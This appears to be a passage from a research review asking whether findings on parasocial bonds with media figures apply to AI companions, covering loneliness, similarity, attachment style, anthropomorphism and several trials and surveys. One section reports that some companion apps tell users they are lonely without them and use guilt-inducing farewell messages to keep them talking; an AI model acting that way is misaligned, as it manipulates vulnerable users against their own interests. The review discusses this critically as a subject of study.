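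From the first session, people felt that Study Bot was aware of them about as much as their own companion was. Replying to what a person says seems to create the feeling of contact at once, even without a name or a face, but a lasting bond seems to need something more. Disclosure became more intimate over the four weeks, as the loop predicts, but the bond did not grow with it.

The dip came in the week that Study Bot began to draw on earlier conversations, when a simple version of the loop would predict a rise. The novelty may have worn off, or people may have expected more of a chatbot that remembered them. There was no version of Study Bot without memory for comparison.

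People who rated their own companion highly also tended to rate Study Bot highly on every measure. This resembles the finding that television viewers differ greatly in how readily they bond after equal exposure. Because everyone in the study already used a companion, it also limits what the study can show about newcomers. Less engaged participants were more likely to drop out, which probably inflated the later ratings. The safest reading is that four conversations changed the average bond little, much as four episodes of *The Biggest Loser* did.

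### Is the bond parasocial?

Cambridge Dictionary chose "parasocial" as its word of the year for 2025, and its definition covered bonds with AI as well as with celebrities and fictional characters. Researchers also apply the word to AI. *CoMPASS* (2026), for example, is a benchmark for how far language models reinforce "parasocial behavior" in multi-turn conversations. Others think applying the label to AI is a mistake.

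The best argument for keeping the term "parasocial" is that the AI has nothing at stake. The philosopher Oluwaseun Damilola Sanwoolu sets out this idea, developed with John Symons, in Religion Unplugged's *AI Companions Can Give Support, But Distort What A Relationship Really Is*. A friend's visit after a hard week means something because the friend gave up something else to be there. Sanwoolu and Symons call this the opportunity cost of attention. An AI companion gives up nothing to attend to you, and it can give the same attention to thousands of people at once. Sanwoolu doesn't use the word "parasocial", but if the argument is right, the relationship stays one-sided in this respect however much the AI talks.

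In *Ghosting the Machine* (2026), Jaime Banks, a researcher at Syracuse University, argues against calling relationships with AI companions "parasocial". In Horton and Wohl's account, the performer controlled the relationship and the two sides could not develop it together. Neither condition holds in a conversation where each message depends on the one before. Banks defines reciprocity as an exchange in which each side's behaviour depends on the other's, which doesn't require two humans, equal partners, or intentions.

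Banks considers three objections:

- The relationship is unequal, and the AI is not free to refuse. Banks replies that parents and children are unequal too, and nobody calls their relationship parasocial.
- The AI's feelings are a fiction. Banks answers that users generally know they are talking to a machine and take it into account, and that we can't be certain about anybody else's mind either.
- Users project feelings onto something that has none. People also do this with their dogs, Banks points out, and if projection were enough, nearly every relationship would be parasocial.

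Banks is right about the structure of the exchange. But the definition of reciprocity is so minimal that a game of chess against a computer would meet it, so we can't use it to identify which exchanges turn into relationships. It also doesn't answer Sanwoolu's objection, because both parties can respond in a conversation while only one gives anything up for it.

Banks's practical argument is that researchers who assume the other party doesn't answer will tend to choose questions suited to broadcasting and fail to measure how users and companions repair trust, set boundaries or negotiate roles.

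Namvarpour and colleagues take a third position, that this is a distinctive, relationship-like form of attachment. The Reddit users went to one system for comfort, roleplay, care and practice for difficult conversations, and they could change its personality as they went. Neither a friend nor a television character offers that combination. This may well be a good description, but it does not by itself predict who will become dependent on the system.

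### Attachment and the urge to give care

In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), De Freitas and his colleagues placed bonds with AI companions alongside "other so-called parasocial relationships", while noting that they were more symmetric and personalised than most. In the 2026 paper, he instead argues that they are attachment relationships, because companion users show all four established markers of attachment. Classifying them this way avoids much of the dispute about reciprocity, since people can also become attached to celebrities and even to objects.

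The first is keeping close. In interviews, 14 Replika users described talking to the app every day, sometimes for hours, and some left it open while they worked. Replika users in another study felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, whereas ChatGPT users ranked the chatbot below every human relationship they were asked about.

The second marker is separation distress, for which De Freitas cites users' reactions when a company changes or removes a companion. The third is using the companion as a safe haven, or a source of comfort in distress, for which he relies mainly on the loneliness experiments. The last is a secure base, which means drawing enough confidence from the bond to do other things. One six-week study found that students who used a wellness companion felt more connected to their university than students without it. De Freitas concedes that the evidence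 for this marker is the most tentative.

The argument is persuasive as applied to some users, but the evidence comes from different groups, so it doesn't show that the same people have all four markers. Several findings concern people who had chosen Replika and kept using it. Opening the app in spare moments is also weak evidence that users are trying to stay close to the companion, since people check the news in the same way.

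De Freitas goes further and calls AI companions "hyper" attachment objects because they combine features that other targets of attachment have only in part. A simplified version of his comparison is below. "Yes" means a feature is at least partly typical, and "sentient" means people perceive an inner life, whether or not there is one.

| Feature | Objects | Celebrities | Pets | People | AI companions |
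|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal | | | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Empathetic | | | | Yes | Yes |
| Available on demand | Yes | | Yes | | Yes |
| Sentient | | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Validating | | | | Yes | Yes |
| Non-judgmental | | | Yes | | Yes |
| Elicits caregiving | | | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These are De Freitas's judgements about typical cases, not measurements. They suggest why companions might produce strong attachment, but the number of features is a poor predictor of how strong the attachment will be. Pets have five of the seven features and companions have all seven, yet Replika users expected to mourn a beloved pet more than their companion.

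The last row contains De Freitas's most original claim. Humans have one system that makes them seek comfort and another that makes them give it when someone seems distressed or vulnerable. A celebrity rarely asks a particular fan for care, but a companion can tell its user that it is lonely without her, and some apps do so in farewell messages. A user who leaves then gives up a source of comfort and also abandons someone who appears to need her. He thinks adolescents may be especially susceptible, as may older people with nobody left to look after.

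The Reddit posts show some sign of this. Users felt guilty when a companion seemed hurt by their absence or by an offline relationship, even though they knew the companion was artificial. Horton and Wohl, by contrast, assumed that a television viewer was free of obligation and could simply stop watching.

### Where the views predict different things

If the bond is parasocial in the old sense, its strength should depend mostly on the familiar predictors, such as how similar the figure seems to the user and how much the user liked it at first. As long as replies are warm, it should matter little whether they address the details of what the user said. If Banks is right, addressing those details should matter a great deal, and so should how the user and the companion recover from a misunderstanding. A trial could test this by giving some users sympathetic but general replies and others equally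 sympathetic replies that respond to exactly what they wrote. Hwang and colleagues gave everyone the same chatbot, so their study can't show which account is right.

Sanwoolu's argument has more bearing on what the bond can provide than on how strong it will be. If people value attention because the giver gives something up to provide it, support from a companion should eventually be worth less to them than the same support from a person. De Freitas cites one experiment in which daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer reduced loneliness more than daily texting with a companion. This result fits the argument, but the human pairs had also met briefly in person, and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations.

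The attachment view predicts that people will seek out the companion particularly when they are distressed, and that losing it will cause grief rather than the annoyance of losing a useful app. Total hours of use would be a poor measure of attachment, because someone who chats for an hour out of boredom may be less attached than someone who writes for five minutes whenever she is frightened.

De Freitas derives two further predictions from his account of caregiving. First, making users more attached, for example through personalisation, should make a companion's appeals for care more effective at keeping them in the conversation. Researchers could test this in a trial that varies both attachment and appeals. Second, guilt and a sense of responsibility should help explain why some users give up time with people for time with the companion, even after allowing for how much comfort they seek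 from it. This is harder to establish, because researchers can randomise how needy a companion sounds but not how guilty a user feels about leaving it.

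## Whether loneliness predicts the bond

Parasocial researchers have tested for decades whether loneliness predicts attachment among media audiences, and their results, taken together, do not support the idea. It is an obvious hypothesis for AI companions as well. Horton and Wohl thought it reasonable for lonely people to look for company on television, and a companion that answers at any hour would seem to suit them even better.

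### Replacing friends or adding to them

The compensation hypothesis holds that people form parasocial bonds to replace relationships they lack. It draws on the theory that everyone needs lasting social ties. *Perceived anthropomorphism of AI and belongingness need* explains that people whose need goes unmet may turn to "social surrogates" such as a favourite television show or a digital pet. A widower who watches the same newsreader over supper every evening would be a typical case. If the hypothesis is right, lonelier people should on average have stronger parasocial bonds.

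The rival view is that parasocial bonds extend ordinary sociability. People take to a newsreader for the same reasons they take to a neighbour, such as seeing him as similar to themselves. On this view, loneliness should make little difference, and whatever helps friendships form should matter a great deal. Bond told Dolan the debate was about whether these relationships supplement friendships or compensate for what is missing from them.

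Some lonely viewers may grow fond of a character while others withdraw from everyone, including television hosts, and the two groups could cancel out in an average. An average near zero would therefore be evidence against compensation as a general rule, but it wouldn't rule out compensation in individuals such as the widower.

### What 120 studies found

Tukachinsky, Walter and Saucier (2020), in *Antecedents and Effects of Parasocial Relationships*, pooled 120 studies from four decades. They found no significant relationship between social deficiencies, such as loneliness, and parasocial relationships. The bonds were strongly correlated with factors that help people become friends, such as homophily (how similar the figure seems to oneself). The bonds also correlated with identification (seeing events from the character's position) and transportation (becoming absorbed in the story). Tukachinsky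 and colleagues take this as support for the view that parasocial relationships extend social life rather than substitute for it.

This meta-analysis is the best evidence on media audiences, since a single survey can easily produce or miss a modest correlation by chance. But it also covered the effects of parasocial relationships, such as persuasion, so its test of compensation presumably rests on only some of the 120 studies. Some newer evidence also conflicts with it. *I'll be online for you* (Ouvrein, 2026) found that people with stronger bonds to social media influencers were lonelier. One correlation does not overturn a meta-analysis, but it may be a sign that influencers differ from the newsreaders and soap characters of earlier decades.

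The null result also doesn't rule out a narrower kind of compensation. Stein and colleagues read the same meta-analysis as showing no link with loneliness in general but a strong one with more immediate social needs. Wanting company at a particular moment may matter more than being lonely in general. That would fit Bond's pandemic panel study, in which people who had lost more face-to-face contact grew closer to media figures. It would also fit the meta-analysis's finding that parasocial relationships and parasocial interactions are only moderately correlated. A lonely viewer could feel a strong sense of contact with a host during a programme without forming a closer lasting bond.

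Measurement problems probably inflate the link between similarity and the parasocial bond, but they are unlikely to account for all of it. In her introduction to *The Oxford Handbook of Parasocial Experiences*, Rebecca Tukachinsky Forster notes that several contributors found a gap between theory and measurement. Many studies that were supposed to measure parasocial bonds measured something related, such as liking or similarity. If a questionnaire about the bond includes questions about how similar the figure is to the viewer, its scores will correlate with similarity even if similarity has no real connection to the bond. Lee and colleagues asked live-stream viewers about similar attitudes separately and still found that similarity strongly predicted the bond.

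If all this carried over to AI companions, lonely people would be no more attached to them than anyone else.

### Lonely people and later chatbot use

The best test so far is a panel study, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026), which surveyed adults four times over 12 months. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, gives the details. Of the 2,149 participants, half lived in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States, Canada and Australia. All four surveys were completed by 979 people, and another 466 completed three. Each survey asked how often people had used chatbots in the past four months for social purposes, such as regular conversation, companionship or advice on life decisions. Between 26% and 30% had done so in each survey, and the average frequency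 did not change significantly over the year.

Folk and Dunn measured loneliness with a single question about how emotionally isolated from other people participants had felt, and with a broader measure of how socially connected they felt. People who felt less connected used chatbots more for social purposes four months later. According to Hedrih, so did people who felt more isolated. Increased chatbot use also predicted more emotional isolation later, but it did not significantly predict lower social connection.

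Elizabeth Dunn's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that social connection is part of a fairly stable self-image, which a few months of chatting would hardly change. If someone's score barely moves from one survey to the next, there is little change for chatbot use to predict. The score can still predict chatbot use, because scores differ from person to person. Stability would therefore explain why the broader measure predicted chatbot use but chatbot use didn't predict changes in the measure.

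The measures may also capture different kinds of loneliness. Ciriello, Gal and Turel (2026), in *Not a Silver Bullet for Loneliness*, distinguish emotional loneliness, the lack of an attachment figure, from social loneliness, the lack of a wider network. A woman who starts telling a chatbot about her quarrels and stops telling her sister could become more emotionally isolated while still seeing as many people at work and in her choir. The panel doesn't show that this happened, but such a change would produce the same pattern.

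Chance is another possible explanation. A single question is less reliable than a scale of several, and the analyses were exploratory, so the researchers were looking for patterns more than testing a prediction fixed in advance. One significant result and one non-significant result also don't prove that the two differ, since the underlying estimates may be close together. Folk and Dunn urge caution too. Of the two paths, the one from loneliness to chatbot use is better supported because it appeared with both measures.

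Participants who had been through a breakup tended to feel less connected four months later, but they did not use chatbots more, and neither did people who had moved house or become parents. This fits poorly with the idea that people use chatbots to compensate for missing relationships, since the newly single should have been among the first to do so. But few people go through a breakup in any four months, so the study could have missed a real effect.

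### Loneliness in six European countries

For *Individual and well-being factors associated with social chatbot usage*, Latikka, Bergdahl and colleagues (2025) surveyed adults in six countries in autumn 2023. They asked about using social chatbots as a form of friendship, which is closer to companionship than asking for advice. The numbers of users below are calculated from their percentages.

| Country | Respondents | Social chatbot users | Use linked with loneliness |
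|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 1,095 | 134 (12.2%) | No |
| France | 1,014 | 149 (14.7%) | Yes |
| Germany | 900 | 87 (9.7%) | Yes |
| Ireland | 588 | 51 (8.7%) | No |
| Italy | 1,099 | 197 (17.9%) | Yes |
| Poland | 967 | 123 (12.7%) | Yes |

The lack of a link with loneliness in Ireland may just reflect the small number of users there. That explanation works less well for Finland, which had more users than Germany. Psychological distress was a more consistent predictor. Users were more distressed than non-users in all six countries. Distressed people are often lonely too, so some of the apparent effect of loneliness may come from anxiety or low mood.

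Dolan (2025) reports in *Scientists observe “striking” link between social AI chatbots and psychological distress* that how often people met others face to face was not associated with chatbot use in any of the countries. This is consistent with the result for loneliness, because loneliness is a perceived gap between the connection people want and the connection they have (*When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*). Someone can see colleagues all day and still feel very lonely. But the finding counts against the simplest version of compensation, in which people talk to a chatbot because nobody else is around.

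Latikka and colleagues surveyed people only once, and if Folk and Dunn are right that the influence runs both ways, chatbot use caused part of the European link. The same caution applies to Herbener and Damholdt's one-time survey of Danish high-school students, which PsyPost's *Do chatbots fill a social void?* covers. Ciriello and colleagues report that the adolescents in that survey who turned to chatbots were lonelier and felt less supported than those who did not.

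### Why the results differ from those for television

A natural explanation is that a partner who answers is a better substitute for human company. *Loneliness to consumption intention* applies the compensation argument to companion apps for similar reasons.

But lonely people also respond to figures that don't answer. In *Older adults' social responses to AI virtual humans in digital kinship contexts*, lonelier participants reported more social presence (the sense of being with someone) and more empathy in response to AI characters in short one-way videos. The researchers propose that this is because watching a video carries almost no risk of rejection. When they looked for combinations of conditions that went with a strong response, loneliness was central only where perceived similarity was also central, and its role weakened in further checks. They suggest that the need for connection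 amplifies other influences. Perhaps loneliness strengthens a person's response mainly to characters who seem familiar.

So loneliness can predict a bond even with a figure that never replies, though replies may strengthen the link. A study could test this by asking the same people how lonely they are and how close they feel to a favourite television character and to their AI companion. If replies do strengthen the link, loneliness should predict closeness to the companion better than closeness to the character. For now, one can only compare separate studies of different people, which is a poor substitute.

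A better-supported explanation is that starting to use a chatbot and bonding with it are different outcomes. Folk and Dunn measured how often people used chatbots socially, Latikka and colleagues measured whether people used them at all, and the meta-analysis covered the bond. Nearly everyone already watches television, and researchers typically ask people about a favourite figure, so their studies provide little evidence about who seeks company in the first place. Lonely people may be quicker than others to start using a chatbot without becoming any fonder of it.

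In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. People with fewer close social ties were more likely to say that companionship was their main reason for using it and more inclined to tell the chatbot personal things, but they did not use it more intensively. The first two associations were small. Network size, age, gender, relationship status and length of use together explained only about 3% of the differences between users. The association between network size and companionship disappeared when the researchers looked for companionship in users' chat histories instead of asking about motives. Single people were, if anything, less likely than those in relationships to use the chatbot mainly for companionship, the opposite of what we would expect if people used it to compensate for missing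 relationships.

However, people can have few close ties without being lonely. Ciriello and colleagues measured loneliness itself, along with emotional intimacy with the companion, among 277 active users recruited mainly from online Replika communities. Users who were one standard deviation lonelier scored, on average, only 0.13 standard deviations higher on intimacy. Age was about twice as strong a predictor, with older users reporting more intimacy. Here too, the average combines people who respond differently, since loneliness was associated with intimacy only among users with an insecure attachment style.

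An association of 0.13 is much closer to the null result for television than the studies of chatbot use would suggest. It may be an underestimate, though, because everyone in the sample already had a companion. Lonely people may try one readily, while people with many friends may do so only if the technology fascinates them. The least lonely users would then be unusually enthusiastic, making loneliness seem less important to the bond than it is. Researchers could avoid this bias by giving companions to a broad sample of newcomers and measuring their loneliness beforehand.

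People's reasons for starting to use an AI companion don't reliably predict how they will use it later. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again after about a year. Those who had used it more intensively at the start later used it more for companionship, and not only those who had come for company. More intensive initial use also predicted continued use, but naming companionship as the main purpose did not. The study did not test whether loneliness affects these patterns, which the researchers list as an open question.

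The last explanation, that the studies measured loneliness differently, has less support, because general measures of loneliness were not too blunt to detect a link with chatbot use. In the European survey, scores on a short version of a standard general scale were associated with chatbot use in four countries. Folk and Dunn's broad, stable measure also predicted later use. The distinction between lacking company and wanting it may still be worth keeping. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people with a stronger desire to connect socially also saw the chatbot as more human, and a person can have that desire without being especially lonely.

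Parasocial research finds that, on average, loneliness does not predict the bond. It is hard to say whether a null result transfers to AI companions, but the closest label is "carries over in changed form". Loneliness does predict who turns to a chatbot for social purposes, and a year-long panel supports this. Among people who already have a companion, it is at best a weak predictor of closeness, and whether it predicts how that closeness develops is untested. Lonely people are therefore more likely than others to become users, but the most attached users are not necessarily the loneliest.

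### Whether similarity carries over

Perceived similarity has stronger support, from both the meta-analysis and work on live streaming. Researchers can also randomise it. *Shared Similarity Between Humans and Chatbots* reports three experiments, one each on attitudes, personality and experiences, with 205 participants in total. People were more willing to seek support from a chatbot that shared their attitudes, partly because they felt closer to it. Shared experiences had a similar effect, and also made the chatbot seem better able to help.

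The effect of personality is less clear. In the same experiments, people preferred to seek support from a chatbot that seemed extroverted. In *Birds of a feather flock together*, an earlier study of chatbots that recommend products, extroverts were more satisfied with an extroverted chatbot and introverts with a reserved one. Shoppers and people in distress want different things from a chatbot, so the two results needn't conflict. Together they suggest that matching a companion's personality to its user's will not always make the user feel closer to it.

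These experiments measured satisfaction, closeness or willingness to seek support, and no participant had an established relationship with the chatbot. Similarity, at least in attitudes and experiences, therefore carries over as a predictor of closeness to an unfamiliar chatbot. Its effect on a lasting bond with a companion is untested.

The long-term effect may well be harder to measure than it was for television, because a Character.AI user can write a character's personality herself, while a viewer has to take a character as written. A user already fond of her companion may gradually make it more like her, so that similarity results from the bond as well as contributing to it. To separate these effects, researchers would have to randomly assign companions with similar or dissimilar attitudes, stop users from editing them and follow the bond for months. As the New Brunswick study suggests,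 they would also need to measure the bond's growth separately from its strength.

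## Attachment style, age and seeing the AI as human

Ciriello and colleagues found that loneliness was associated with greater intimacy only among users with an insecure attachment style, so attachment style may predict who grows close to a companion better than loneliness does. Attachment style is a person's habitual way of relating to close others. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students* (2026) explains that psychologists usually measure it in adults along two dimensions, anxiety and avoidance. People high in anxiety fear rejection and want a great deal of closeness, while people high in avoidance are uncomfortable with intimacy and keep their distance. People low in both are secure.

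### Anxious and avoidant viewers

In the classic parasocial study of attachment style, Cole and Leets (1999) asked university students about their bond with a favourite television personality and measured their attachment style in two ways. Anxious students had the strongest bonds and avoidant students the weakest, with secure students in between. This is plausible, because a television personality cannot reject viewers, which should appeal to people who fear rejection, and people who dislike closeness have little reason to seek it from television.

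Later research mostly supports the result for anxiety. *An Attachment Perspective on Favorite Media Figures* (MacNeill and DiTommaso, 2021) cites several studies in which anxious people had stronger bonds with their favourite figures. *Insecure Adult Attachment Predicts Engagement with Narrative Fiction*, by Rain, found that anxiety predicted both the feeling of contact during viewing and the lasting relationship. Cohen's 1997 study of unmarried people is a partial exception, because it found a link with attachment only among those who were dating someone. If anxious viewers were making up for the lack of a partner, one would expect the link among those who weren't dating.

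Findings on avoidant attachment are inconsistent. PsyPost's *People with insecure attachment are more likely to form illusory parasocial relationships* describes Rain and Raymond Mar's study of 150 students, in which both anxious and avoidant students scored higher on parasocial interaction. The studies that MacNeill and DiTommaso cite show no consistent link. In Rain's thesis, avoidance predicted identifying with characters. Perhaps avoidant people prefer imagining themselves as a character to imagining themselves with one, and only some questionnaires pick this up.

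Researchers have usually explained the result for anxiety by suggesting that media figures are safe substitutes for unreliable partners. MacNeill and DiTommaso tested this by asking 200 adults in the United States and Canada to name their favourite television figure and rate its personality on 16 traits. If the explanation were right, anxious people should have chosen warm, sensitive and emotionally stable figures. Instead, they tended to rate their favourites as more apprehensive (r = .33), more tense (r = .27), worse at reasoning (r = −.25) and less self-reliant (r = −.21). These correlations are modest, and the largest corresponds to about 11% of the variation in the ratings.

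Rain and Mar's second study seems to contradict this. Anxious participants' favourite characters were more invested in their relationships, which the researchers took as a preference for nurturing characters, and avoidant participants' favourites were more autonomous. But in both studies, people chose figures who resembled them, since anxious people are also very invested in relationships. Similarity therefore explains both sets of choices better than safety does, although MacNeill and DiTommaso admit that it doesn't explain why anxious people's bonds are stronger. The character ratings also came from the participants, and an anxious viewer may see worry in a character who seems calm to everyone else.

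Anxiety about abandonment may predict how strong a bond is but not whether it will grow. In Bond's panel study during the pandemic, closeness to media figures increased more among people with less of this anxiety.

### Anxious users of AI

An anxious user can ask her companion as often as she likes whether it still cares about her, and it will answer every time. Television characters can't do this, so anxiety could well matter more for companions than for media figures. That would fit De Freitas's view that companions are "hyper" attachment objects.

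The evidence from AI users is thin and mixed. *Techno-emotional projection in human–GenAI relationships*, a conceptual review, cites studies in which both anxious and avoidant people were more likely to engage emotionally with generative AI and to see it as reliable support. The survey of 666 Chinese adults in *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* suggests that anxiety strengthens the path to dependence. That analysis was exploratory, and the researchers surveyed people only once and recruited them through online communities of companion users.

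By contrast, *Trust, Anxious Attachment, and Conversational AI Adoption Intentions in Digital Counseling* describes work by Gillath and colleagues in which more anxiously attached people trusted AI less. Participants' trust fell when the researchers made them more anxious and rose when the researchers made them feel more secure. Temporarily changing someone's mood only approximates a lifelong attachment style, but it is about as close as an experiment can get. However, the researchers asked about AI in general, and someone who wouldn't trust an algorithm to approve her mortgage may still want comfort from an AI companion.

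### The trial with 981 people

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed a much larger group for long enough to see whether individual differences predicted later outcomes. They randomly assigned 981 people to one of nine groups and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it.

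The nine groups combined three ways of communicating with three kinds of conversation. Participants typed to the chatbot, spoke with a version that had a neutral voice, or spoke with one that had an engaging voice. They talked about anything they liked, about personal matters, or about impersonal ones. Those assigned personal or impersonal conversations received a new prompt each day to start them off.

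The assigned conditions had no significant effects on loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. An earlier version of the paper, from March 2025, described some differences between voice and text, which popular accounts still repeat, but the revised analysis in October did not support them. This is reasonable evidence that an engaging voice does not by itself make people lonelier or more dependent within a month. It is weak evidence about companion apps with invented characters, because every group talked to the same general-purpose assistant.

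Averaged over all the groups in Fang and colleagues' study, people became slightly less lonely and spent slightly less time with others. The study had no group without a chatbot, so both changes might have happened anyway.

The result that attracted most attention was that participants who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier, spent less time with people, and showed more dependence and problematic use, whichever group they were in. These associations were small. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* reports coefficients between 0.03 and 0.06 in absolute value.

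The trial by Fang and colleagues does not establish that heavier chatbot use makes people lonelier or less social. It randomised the type of chatbot and the topic, but participants chose how long to continue beyond five minutes. Suppose two people are in the same group. One stops after five minutes every day. The other does the same until his flatmate moves out in the second week, then starts talking to ChatGPT for 40 minutes a night. The flatmate's departure explains why, by the fourth week, he is lonelier, sees fewer people and uses the chatbot heavily.

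Adjusting for how lonely people were on the first day would not solve this, because the flatmate was still there then. The worry is realistic, since people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more in the year-long panel in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* To find out whether heavy use does harm, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different amounts of use, such as five minutes or an hour a day. They would also have to compare the groups as assigned, even if some people ignored the instruction.

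In MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI study finds links between ChatGPT use and loneliness*, Fang is wary of people concluding that more ChatGPT use will necessarily have bad consequences, because the study did not treat time as a main factor and had no comparison group of non-users.

People who trusted the chatbot more, or felt more socially attracted to it, showed more emotional dependence and problematic use. But these attitudes are towards a particular chatbot, so they may be early signs of a bond as much as causes of one. The March version of the paper also reported that people with a stronger tendency to become attached to others ended up lonelier. This tendency is closer to attachment style, but the finding doesn't show whether these people formed a closer bond with the chatbot.

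If anxious people trust AI less, and people who trust it less depend on it less, distrust may partly protect them from the dependence that their need for reassurance encourages. A study that reported only the average effect of anxiety could miss both influences. Researchers have not yet tested whether the parasocial findings on attachment style apply to AI companions. The finding for anxiety is fairly solid, but no study has followed AI users over time and shown that anxious people form stronger bonds with companions. For avoidance, the parasocial findings themselves are inconsistent.

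### Who sees the chatbot as human

Attachment anxiety may also matter because it affects how people see the AI. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, by Guingrich and Graziano, cites work in which attachment anxiety was a better predictor than loneliness of anthropomorphism, the tendency to attribute human qualities to nonhuman things.

The closest parasocial equivalent to seeing an AI as human is how strongly a viewer feels that the figure is present. The match is inexact because viewers already know that a newsreader is human. In the New Brunswick study, students who felt more in contact with a character had a stronger bond with it. If this carries over to AI companions, people who find a companion more human should also feel closer to it.

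Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 American adults to either chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Participants uploaded time-stamped screenshots as proof and averaged 6.6 days of use a week. Of the 155 who finished, 78 were in the Replika group and 77 in the games group. They answered questionnaires on the first day and at the end of each week.

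The groups did not differ significantly at any point in loneliness, social health (roughly, how satisfied people are with their social lives) or how much they thought the daily task had affected their relationships. The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company, support and someone to talk to after one and two weeks, but the difference had disappeared by the third. Talking to a chatbot may temporarily increase people's desire for company, or at least it seems not to have satisfied that desire here.

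Guingrich and Graziano then looked at differences within each group. The table shows correlations, and asterisks mark the statistically significant ones. "Social impact" is how much participants thought the task had affected their social interactions and their relationships with family and friends, for better or worse.

| Correlation | Replika | Word games |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness on day 1 and later anthropomorphism | 0.03 | −0.04 |
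| Wish to connect on day 1 and later anthropomorphism | 0.40* | 0.07 |
| Anthropomorphism and size of social impact | 0.52* | 0.33* |
| Anthropomorphism and how helpful the impact was, day 21 | 0.71* | 0.16 |

Some experimental evidence supports the link between wanting company and seeing Replika as more human. In earlier work that Guingrich and Graziano cite, researchers told some participants that they were the type to end up alone, and those participants then saw machines as having more of a mind. Being told this presumably made them want company, even if they were not lonely people.

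Participants who saw Replika as more human also reported more impact on their relationships with people, and mostly thought it had helped. Guingrich and Graziano propose that wanting to connect leads people to anthropomorphise the chatbot, and that anthropomorphising it makes its effects carry over into the rest of their social lives. In their statistical model, anthropomorphism accounts for about 57% of the association between the wish to connect and the reported impact.

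The first step of this chain is plausible, and the order of measurement supports it, but the second is much weaker. Guingrich and Graziano did not randomise anthropomorphism, and they measured it in the same questionnaires as the impact, so people who liked Replika may have rated it highly on both. People who saw Replika as more human tended to believe it had improved their relationships, but on the separate social health scale they were not significantly more satisfied with their social lives.

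The researchers also expected vulnerable people to report larger effects. They used measures such as mental health, loneliness and self-esteem to divide the Replika group into 31 more vulnerable and 47 less vulnerable people, and found no significant difference between them. With groups this small, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

In a follow-up survey four weeks after the trial, 62% of the word-game players who answered had continued to play after it ended, compared with 22% of the Replika users who had continued to chat. At four weeks, 26 of the 65 players were still playing and 6 of the 65 Replika users were still chatting. So for people who had not chosen a companion themselves, Replika was less habit-forming than Wordle. This is evidence against the idea that companions hook everyone who tries them, but a daily puzzle habit isn't a sign of attachment, and the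 six people who kept talking to Replika may matter most for questions about harm.

Other studies link anthropomorphism more directly to attachment and dependence. Guingrich and Graziano describe a five-week trial by Chandra and colleagues in which people who saw a chatbot as more humanlike were more attached to it. In the Chinese survey, people who saw their companion as more human scored higher on problematic emotional dependence, both directly (β = 0.385) and because they found the interaction more satisfying (β = 0.180). These figures are probably too high, because the human-likeness questions covered whether the AI seemed to understand, and one of the six indicators of dependence was also about feeling understood.

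### Companionship without a mind

People can apparently feel very close to an AI without believing that it feels anything. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) analysed a survey of 467 British and American adults who used AI socially. Three quarters of them named a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT as their companion. Respondents had been with their companion for about 19 months on average, much longer than any of the trials, although a few very long relationships probably raise the average.

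Sahandi and Banks used latent profile analysis, a statistical method that groups people with similar patterns of answers. They grouped participants on five measures: how practical their reasons for using the AI were, how enriching they found the exchange, how in tune with the AI they felt, how capable of feeling they thought it was, and how much it overlapped with their sense of self. For the last measure, participants chose among seven pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees.

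Users fell into five profiles, ranging from people who treated the AI as a useful object to people who had an intimate bond with it. Practical motives and companionship went together, so someone who asks ChatGPT to fix a spreadsheet may well confide in it too. People in the closer profiles felt much more cared for by the AI and more connected to it, but the profiles differed only a little in loneliness. This agrees with the weak link between loneliness and intimacy among Replika users.

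The analysis also found deep companionship among users who did not attribute a mind to the AI. This does not necessarily conflict with Guingrich and Graziano's results, because the two studies measured different things. Sahandi and Banks asked only whether the AI could have experiences such as fear or joy. Guingrich and Graziano's 22 questions also covered whether it could remember and plan, and whether it seemed responsive, natural and lively. A user could believe ChatGPT has all of these other qualities and still be sure that it feels nothing. This distinction fits Hwang and colleagues' finding that perceived agency was associated with a stronger parasocial experience.

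The verdict on seeing the AI as human is therefore "carries over in changed form", as it was for loneliness, but with less support. A capable, responsive partner seems to be enough for a close bond, even if the person doesn't believe it has feelings. The causal order is uncertain, because a close bond may make the companion seem more human, and the chatbot's behaviour may also change what people believe about it.

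The profiles usefully describe how much users differ, but they may not be distinct types of people. Sahandi and Banks interpret them as points on a continuum, and a method that looks for groups can divide a continuum into groups. The choice of measures also shapes the groups. In an earlier typology, Liu and colleagues sorted companion users by their usage, loneliness and problematic use, and found seven groups with names such as "Fulfilled Dependent" and "Lonely Moderate". A user's profile may also change, and one survey can't show whether people move from the practical end to the intimate end over time.

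### Age

Age matters more in practice than the other personal predictors because many laws on AI companions treat users under 18 differently from adults, but it has the least evidence behind it.

Teenagers form parasocial relationships. In a 2017 study, Gleason, Theran and Newberg asked 151 young adolescents about a famous person they were fond of, and about 61% thought of that person as a relationship partner, such as a friend or a mentor. In Tukachinsky and Stever's model, the need to establish an identity helps a bond reach its last stage, which is a reason to expect strong bonds at this age. But the 2017 study included only adolescents, so it cannot show that they bond more strongly than adults do.

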